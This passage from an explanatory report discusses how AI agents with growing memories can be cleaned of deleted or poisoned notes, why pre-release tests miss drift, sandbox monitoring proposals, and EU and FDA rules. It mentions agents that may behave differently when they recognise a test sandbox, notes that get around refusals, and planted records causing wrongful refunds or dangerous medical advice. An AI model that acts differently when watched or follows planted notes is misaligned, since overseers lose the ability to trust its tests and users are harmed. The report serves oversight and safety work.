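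How much a deletion removes depends on what counts as a descendant of the deleted material. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) removes a summary only if it rests entirely on that material. This saves useful memories, but a summary with several sources may still contain a detail from the deleted one. Ameur and colleagues use a stricter rule, counting everything in the model's context when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. Their system calculates each memory's encryption key from the keys of all its sources, so destroying one source's key makes every descendant unreadable, including copies in old backups, without anyone having to find them first.

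The strict approach erases a lot of innocent material. If someone deletes a random share p of messages, a memory that drew on f messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)ᶠ

If each message has a 1% chance of being deleted, a memory written from four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one written from 100 messages has only a 37% chance. In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, and 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. Working from fewer messages at a time also led to better answers, so an organisation that expects to delete data has good reason to have its agent summarise only a few messages at a time.

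For a session in progress, Yao and colleagues go back to the point just before the unwanted text came in and run everything after it again without that text. If a session has T steps and the text arrives at step τ, this takes

T − τ + 1

steps. A false note that arrives at step 41 of 50 costs ten steps to remove. Under controlled conditions the result is identical to an agent that never saw the note, and in their tests it needed about a ninth of the computation of starting again. The shop had to do the same with its weight when it reloaded 0.20 and repeated the honest customer's rating.

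The replay can't take back the 40 payments or the email to the supplier. It also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way, but customers who received refunds would probably have written different messages without them. Ameur and colleagues add that no storage system can erase information that also appears in another message, has already been copied elsewhere, or is in the model's weights.

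### Erasing from the weights

If a developer trains on the shop's records, the kettle rule may reach the weights, where none of these methods applies. Machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model, has a longer history than deletion from agents' memories. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found that 112 dealt with recovery of this general kind, nearly all of them concerning weights.

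Exact unlearning is possible if developers prepare for it. They can divide the training data into parts, save copies of the model along the way, and retrain only from the last copy saved before the model was trained on the unwanted example. This gives the right result for the same reason that replay does, but retraining a large model takes far more computation than replaying ten steps of an agent's session. Developers can use less computation by training the finished model a little further so that it stops producing the unwanted material. Yao and colleagues call the results of such approximate methods notoriously hard to verify.

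Evidence from 2025 gives good reason to be cautious about claims that a model has unlearned something. The circuit breaking that O'Brien and colleagues tested soon failed under further harmless training. In Zheng and colleagues' work with invented biographies, a little training brought back answers that the model seemed to have forgotten. They were studying accidental forgetting, but a developer who tests deliberate unlearning only by asking questions could also wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

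The shop's lessons are easier to erase if the developer has stored them in an adapter instead of the base model. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao and colleagues treat a trained adapter as one more item derived from an agent's records, and try to repair it by training it to suppress the deleted material while keeping its other skills. The developer could also discard the adapter and train a new one on the remaining records, which would remove Monday's note from the weights completely as long as the shop had also found the summary, the policy file and the 40 refunds that came from it.

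## What a test before release still shows

Cleaning up after a bad lesson would matter less if tests before release could show which lessons an agent would learn. The first guarantee is that people use the same system that testers examined. With frozen weights, a given context always produces the same probabilities, so a test result for that context stays valid while the model is in service. But memory changes which contexts come up, and nobody can test them all.

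### More contexts than anyone can test

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1 million. Any token can appear in any position, so the number of possible full contexts is

100,000^1,000,000 = 10^5,000,000

or a 1 followed by five million zeros. A trillion tests a second for a trillion years would cover fewer than 10³² of them. Most of these contexts are gibberish, but the sensible ones are also far too numerous. If a writer had only two reasonable choices at every hundredth token, and no choice anywhere else, there would still be more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ texts.

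Sampling therefore can't show that a model is safe in every context. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, faces the same problem with devices built on generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes a discussion paper in which the agency warns that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its traditional testing to be practical.

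### What a clean result supports

Sampling can still answer a narrower question. Suppose testers draw n contexts at random from the mix that customers produce, and the model handles all of them safely. They can then be 95% confident that its failure rate in that mix is below about

3 / n

because a model that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.1%. The number of possible contexts doesn't appear in the formula. What matters is that the tests come from the same mix as the use.

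Memory changes the mix. Suppose the refund agent passes 3,000 tests with an empty notebook, and six months later a fifth of its sessions load a kind of note that no test included. Its failure rate is now

0.8 × (rate without such a note) + 0.2 × (rate with one)

The tests put an upper bound of 0.1% on the first rate but none on the second. If the agent fails half the time when it reads such a note, its overall failure rate is about 10%, a hundred times that bound. This can happen without any change to the weights, and the test results would still be correct.

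Frozen weights make it easier to retest a model after release and investigate incidents. Testers can load the six-month notebook into the original model, run another 3,000 tests and add the results to the old ones, since both sets come from the same weights. After an incident, they can reload the exact context and see how often the model repeats the mistake. If the model keeps training, the old results apply to weights that are no longer in use, and investigators can repeat the incident only if someone saved the weights from that moment.

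### Why months of memory are hard to imitate

Developers could also test with a full notebook before release. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research, doubts that this would reproduce what happens in real use. One reason is that a deployment can be far larger than any test. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, and each session has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a harmful conclusion. Over 180 days, the chance that at least one session saves a harmful conclusion is 83%. A test of 10,000 sessions would have only a 1% chance of producing one.

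An artificial notebook that developers write to the same size also lacks a real one's history, in which each note influenced what the agent did next and therefore what it saved and kept. Notes that agents reread and copy last longer than others, and a notebook that testers fill in an afternoon hasn't been through that selection. The experiments with misleading memories that researchers wrote themselves have the same limitation.

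Mallen suggests repeating the audits during deployment, although this takes staff the company may want for its next model. The developer can also load the original model without the memory at any time. This copy could help write harmful notes for testers to study or monitor the working agents. A monitor without the memory can't pick up a bad idea from it, but may lack the background to recognise a bad action. Mallen thinks these measures could remove much of the risk while reducing ability only slightly.

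### What developers test now

Developers publish their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that developers generally test the version they are about to release, along with fine-tuned versions and versions without some of the safety training. The tests include single questions, long conversations, tasks for agents, and attempts to make the model misbehave.

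These methods cover learning within a session, but the account includes no routine test of an agent that has been filling a notebook for months. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that developers assume in their tests that a system won't change after release unless somebody fine-tunes it. The benchmarks they cite for learning through stored memory cover only narrow fields.

Their account doesn't compare individual system cards from 2026, so some developers may already test agents with accumulated memory. In 2025 Mallen knew of no leading AI company that had discussed the spread of bad values through memory in its safety policy or research. Unless a system card describes such a test, readers have no good reason to assume that its scores apply to an agent with many saved notes.

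Monitoring after release doesn't necessarily make up for what a test before release misses. Developers set up their filters and reasoning monitors using the version they tested. As the system learns, a monitor may raise false alarms about requests the system now handles well, or miss a new kind of failure.

### Testing the path as well as the start

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system changes as it learns. Evaluators can't usefully compare every note and weight, so they would describe the system by a behavioural profile, a short list of what it can do and tends to do. Psychologists similarly describe people by their traits rather than their full histories. Evaluators would then study which profiles can result from learning and how often, and forecast how a particular deployed system's profile will change.

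Testers would do the mapping in a sandbox, a closed test environment where the system is free to learn. For the refund agent, they might start 100 copies with empty notebooks and give each one 1,000 simulated customers. Some copies would meet scripted customers, including fraudsters, others would meet customers who react to their decisions, and others would choose their own tasks. After every 100 customers, testers would pause the learning, give every copy the same tests of ability and behaviour, and then resume the learning.

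The pause is easy with a frozen model because the software can copy the notebook and block new entries until the tests are over. This also addresses Barez's worry that a learning system would learn from its tests. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested saved copies of their office assistants' memories in much the same way. However, a capable agent might recognise the sandbox and behave differently there, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge.

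The recorded paths can then train a forecasting monitor. Each training example pairs the system's state z and its next inputs with the profile b that testers measured h turns later:

(z_{s,t}, next inputs) → b_{s,t+h}

Such a monitor might estimate a 30% chance that an agent whose notes praise quick refunds will stop requiring photos within the next 200 customers. It has to give well-calibrated probabilities and warn when an agent is becoming harder to predict, but it doesn't have to explain how the agent works inside. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example for learning within a session, a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts a language model's behaviour as evidence builds up in its context.

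They expect mapping to be most useful against gradual drift in ordinary use, because it shows where typical customers tend to lead a system. They rely more on forecasting against attackers, because it might reveal that a series of inputs is steering the system somewhere dangerous.

### Paths that diverge and paths that settle

Forecasting works only if similar starting points lead to similar results. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose the notebooks of two refund agents differ by one word, their behaviour differs by 0.001 on some scale, and the difference doubles every ten sessions. After n sessions it is

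0.001 × 2^(n/10)

which reaches about 1 at session 100. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only another 100 sessions. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this kind of sensitivity plausible for learning through context, notes or weights, but they don't show that any current system has it. A single pair of diverging paths would be enough to demonstrate it. Ruling it out is much harder, because the paths could be well behaved in the sandbox and chaotic elsewhere.

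Mapping has a different weakness. A learning system may have several stable end states, called attractors, and its early experience may decide which one it reaches. Suppose a refund agent's first customers are honest. It notes that customers can be trusted and asks for less evidence, so it never catches the fraudster who would have made it more careful. Another agent meets a fraudster first and demands so much proof that honest customers give up. It records their giving up as more evidence of fraud, so it stays strict.

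If one history in 1,000 leads to the second state, 100 sandbox runs have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of missing it. The simulated customer-service agent that collapsed at round 60 may have moved from one stable state to another, but Shao and colleagues did not test it enough to tell. An attacker makes the problem worse by searching for the rare history, and the bad behaviour may continue long after the attacker has left.

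Both problems depend on the learning rule, so developers could choose rules that avoid them. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive rules, under which differences shrink over time. Suppose the refund agent's score moves halfway back to its tested value of 0.2 every night, and one day's lessons can shift it by at most 0.1. If d is its distance from 0.2, then

new d ≤ d / 2 + 0.1

An agent that starts at d = 0 never moves more than 0.2 from its tested score, so its chance of granting a refund stays between 0.50 and 0.60 however long it works. A real notebook has no single score to pull back, but developers could still limit how much experience a system accumulates, for instance by deleting notes after 30 days. They could also pause and reverse the learning when a monitor can no longer track it. These measures are voluntary, and Pacchiardi and colleagues leave how to require them for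 later work.

They also respond to the objection that perhaps no general-purpose learning system can avoid both chaos and multiple end states. They answer that nobody will know without experiments on today's systems, which is fair but leaves the objection unresolved for now. They argue that output filters are not enough because a filter may miss a newly learned ability or catch it too late. Researchers who work on narrower learning systems can run a full set of tests after every step, but an agent that does many kinds of work and learns separately from each user would need far too many tests.

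Another objection is that nobody can test every agent in advance, because users already build new ones around released models. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that this is a problem, but point out that these agents learn too, so evaluators would need to study how they develop in any case. A harder objection is that developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to find out what they could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is the same, but answer that current tests ignore what a particular system later experiences in use. For frozen models with notes, existing tests could come fairly close to the proposal if testers kept the notes from one test to the next.

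### Limits, logs and continuous certification

Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes four rules for models that learn during deployment. Barez wrote them for models whose weights change, but regulators could apply the same ideas to a frozen model's notes.

| Proposal | Online weight updates | Frozen weights and a growing notebook |
|---|---|---|
| Drift limits that trigger a new evaluation | Can measure changes in weights or in behaviour | Must measure behaviour, because the weights never change |
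| Logs of what the system learned in use | Can list the training examples, but their combined effect is hard to read | Can show every change to the notes in words |
| Separation of stable and changing parts | Needs a new design that protects safety behaviour | Already exists, but notes can still get around refusals |
| Continuous certification | Regulators follow the current weights | Regulators follow the model together with its current notes |

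A drift limit has to measure behaviour to detect changes caused by memory. The refund agent's note raises the chance of a refund from 0.55 to 0.66, a drift of 0.024 on the scale Tiwari and colleagues used. This would exceed a limit of 0.02 on behaviour and trigger a new evaluation. A limit on changes to the weights would never trigger one, because the weights stay the same whatever the notebook contains.

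Barez also wants test reports to state how long their results remain valid, and hopes that interpretability could make frequent checks practical. If researchers knew the 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check those 50 after each batch of updates instead of trying thousands of prompts. The choice of features matters, because the models that Cao and colleagues fine-tuned still recognised harmful requests and would have passed a check for that. A frozen model can't lose these features, but its notes may stop them from affecting the answer, so the check would have to run with the notes loaded.

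None of these proposals is ready to use, as Barez acknowledges. Nobody has agreed on how to measure drift in a general-purpose model or how much of it to allow.

### Does the EU's AI Act cover a growing memory?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, postponed the main requirements for these systems. The requirements now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

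One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, fits agents with memory quite well. As reproduced in AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, it describes monitoring after sale as a way to deal with risks from systems that "continue to 'learn'" once they are on the market. The sentence doesn't mention weights, and an agent that keeps notes and acts on them learns in the ordinary sense, so a regulator could reasonably include it. A company could reply that "learning" here means machine learning, which a frozen model has finished. Recitals help people interpret the law but don't impose duties by themselves.

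The same uncertainty affects the Act's provisions on adaptiveness, feedback loops and substantial modification. If learning means any lasting change in behaviour that results from experience, these provisions can cover a frozen model with a growing notebook. The false note about kettles, for example, created a feedback loop without changing any weights. If learning means only a change to the model, the provisions don't cover the notebook, however much it affects customers.

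The amendments raise a similar question about older products. High-risk systems on the market before the new dates come under the Act only if their designs later change significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. Suppose a company starts using a high-risk agent in November 2027 and lets it take notes for three years. Its behaviour may change a great deal while its design, including the method for saving notes, stays the same. On a plain reading, the agent would remain exempt. A company could make the same argument about a system that updates its weights online if the learning rule was part of the original design, since that system also follows a fixed program.

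The amendments also list codes for the types of system that an inspection body can apply to assess. One code covers "AI systems that learn from their environment", but it belongs to a category that excludes generative and general-purpose AI. Systems based on language models have a separate code, and agentic AI comes under "emerging AI technologies". No code is specifically for language models that learn in use, whether by keeping notes or updating their weights. The codes determine what an inspector may assess and don't set a company's duties.

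Developers who want to study learning before release should have no trouble with the AI Act. The law doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This exemption would cover sandbox trials with simulated customers.

### Medical software that changes by plan

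In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, later changes that follow the plan don't need separate applications.

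The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how this should work for software that contains an AI model. The plan lists the specific changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and the agency can take legal action against a manufacturer that departs from the plan. The current version (2025) keeps the same three parts.

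This is the closest existing rule to approving a product's planned changes instead of a fixed product. The plan has to state how often the device will change, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every device will change in the same way or adapt to its own hospital or patients. The FDA suggests limiting how far automatic changes can go. It also wants the plan to contain a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. That would be difficult for a general-purpose model that learns from whatever its users say.

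A frozen model with a growing memory fits this guidance poorly. The 2024 text describes its scope as "modifications to the AI model" and calls automatic ones "continuous learning", but notes don't modify the model. The law behind the guidance concerns changes to the device, a broader term, but a manufacturer could argue that a note is just data the device handles in normal use. The effect on patients might be the same either way, since misleading records alone led a frozen model to give dangerous medical advice in tests by Shao and colleagues.

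The agency has since begun to look at more than the model. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asked for comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. The law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), reports that the agency recognises these devices can evolve through changes to prompts and retrieval strategies as well as to models. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, quotes the agency as wanting to evaluate the final device as configured, "and not the foundation model standing alone". On this approach, the first guarantee has to hold for the whole system.

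The paper proposes assessing devices the way hospitals assess doctors, who aren't tested on every possible patient. A device would first take standardised tests of knowledge and safety, then be assessed in clinical conditions. One option is shadow deployment, in which the device works alongside staff on real cases but its output doesn't affect anyone's care. This could fill the device's memory with realistic notes before release, but it would leave out some feedback because patients and staff wouldn't be reacting to the device's advice.

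Notes also cause difficulty after release. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new checks. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that generative AI may drift without any distinct change. For example, a notebook can grow by a few lines a day without anyone redesigning the device. The FDA is considering regular repeat tests, clinician reviews of sample outputs, and monitoring for drift. It also asks whether such stronger checks could justify accepting more uncertainty before release.

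Innolitics strongly favours that trade. It argues that a study before release measures a device at only one point in time, and it has proposed testing devices every night. The company sells regulatory and engineering services to device makers, so it has an interest in the outcome. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

Repeat tests would detect drift caused by memory only if testers loaded the notes that each device had accumulated. If a device keeps separate notes at 500 hospitals, there are 500 different systems to test. Retesting a fresh copy with an empty memory would be much less work, but if nothing else had changed, the results would differ only by chance.
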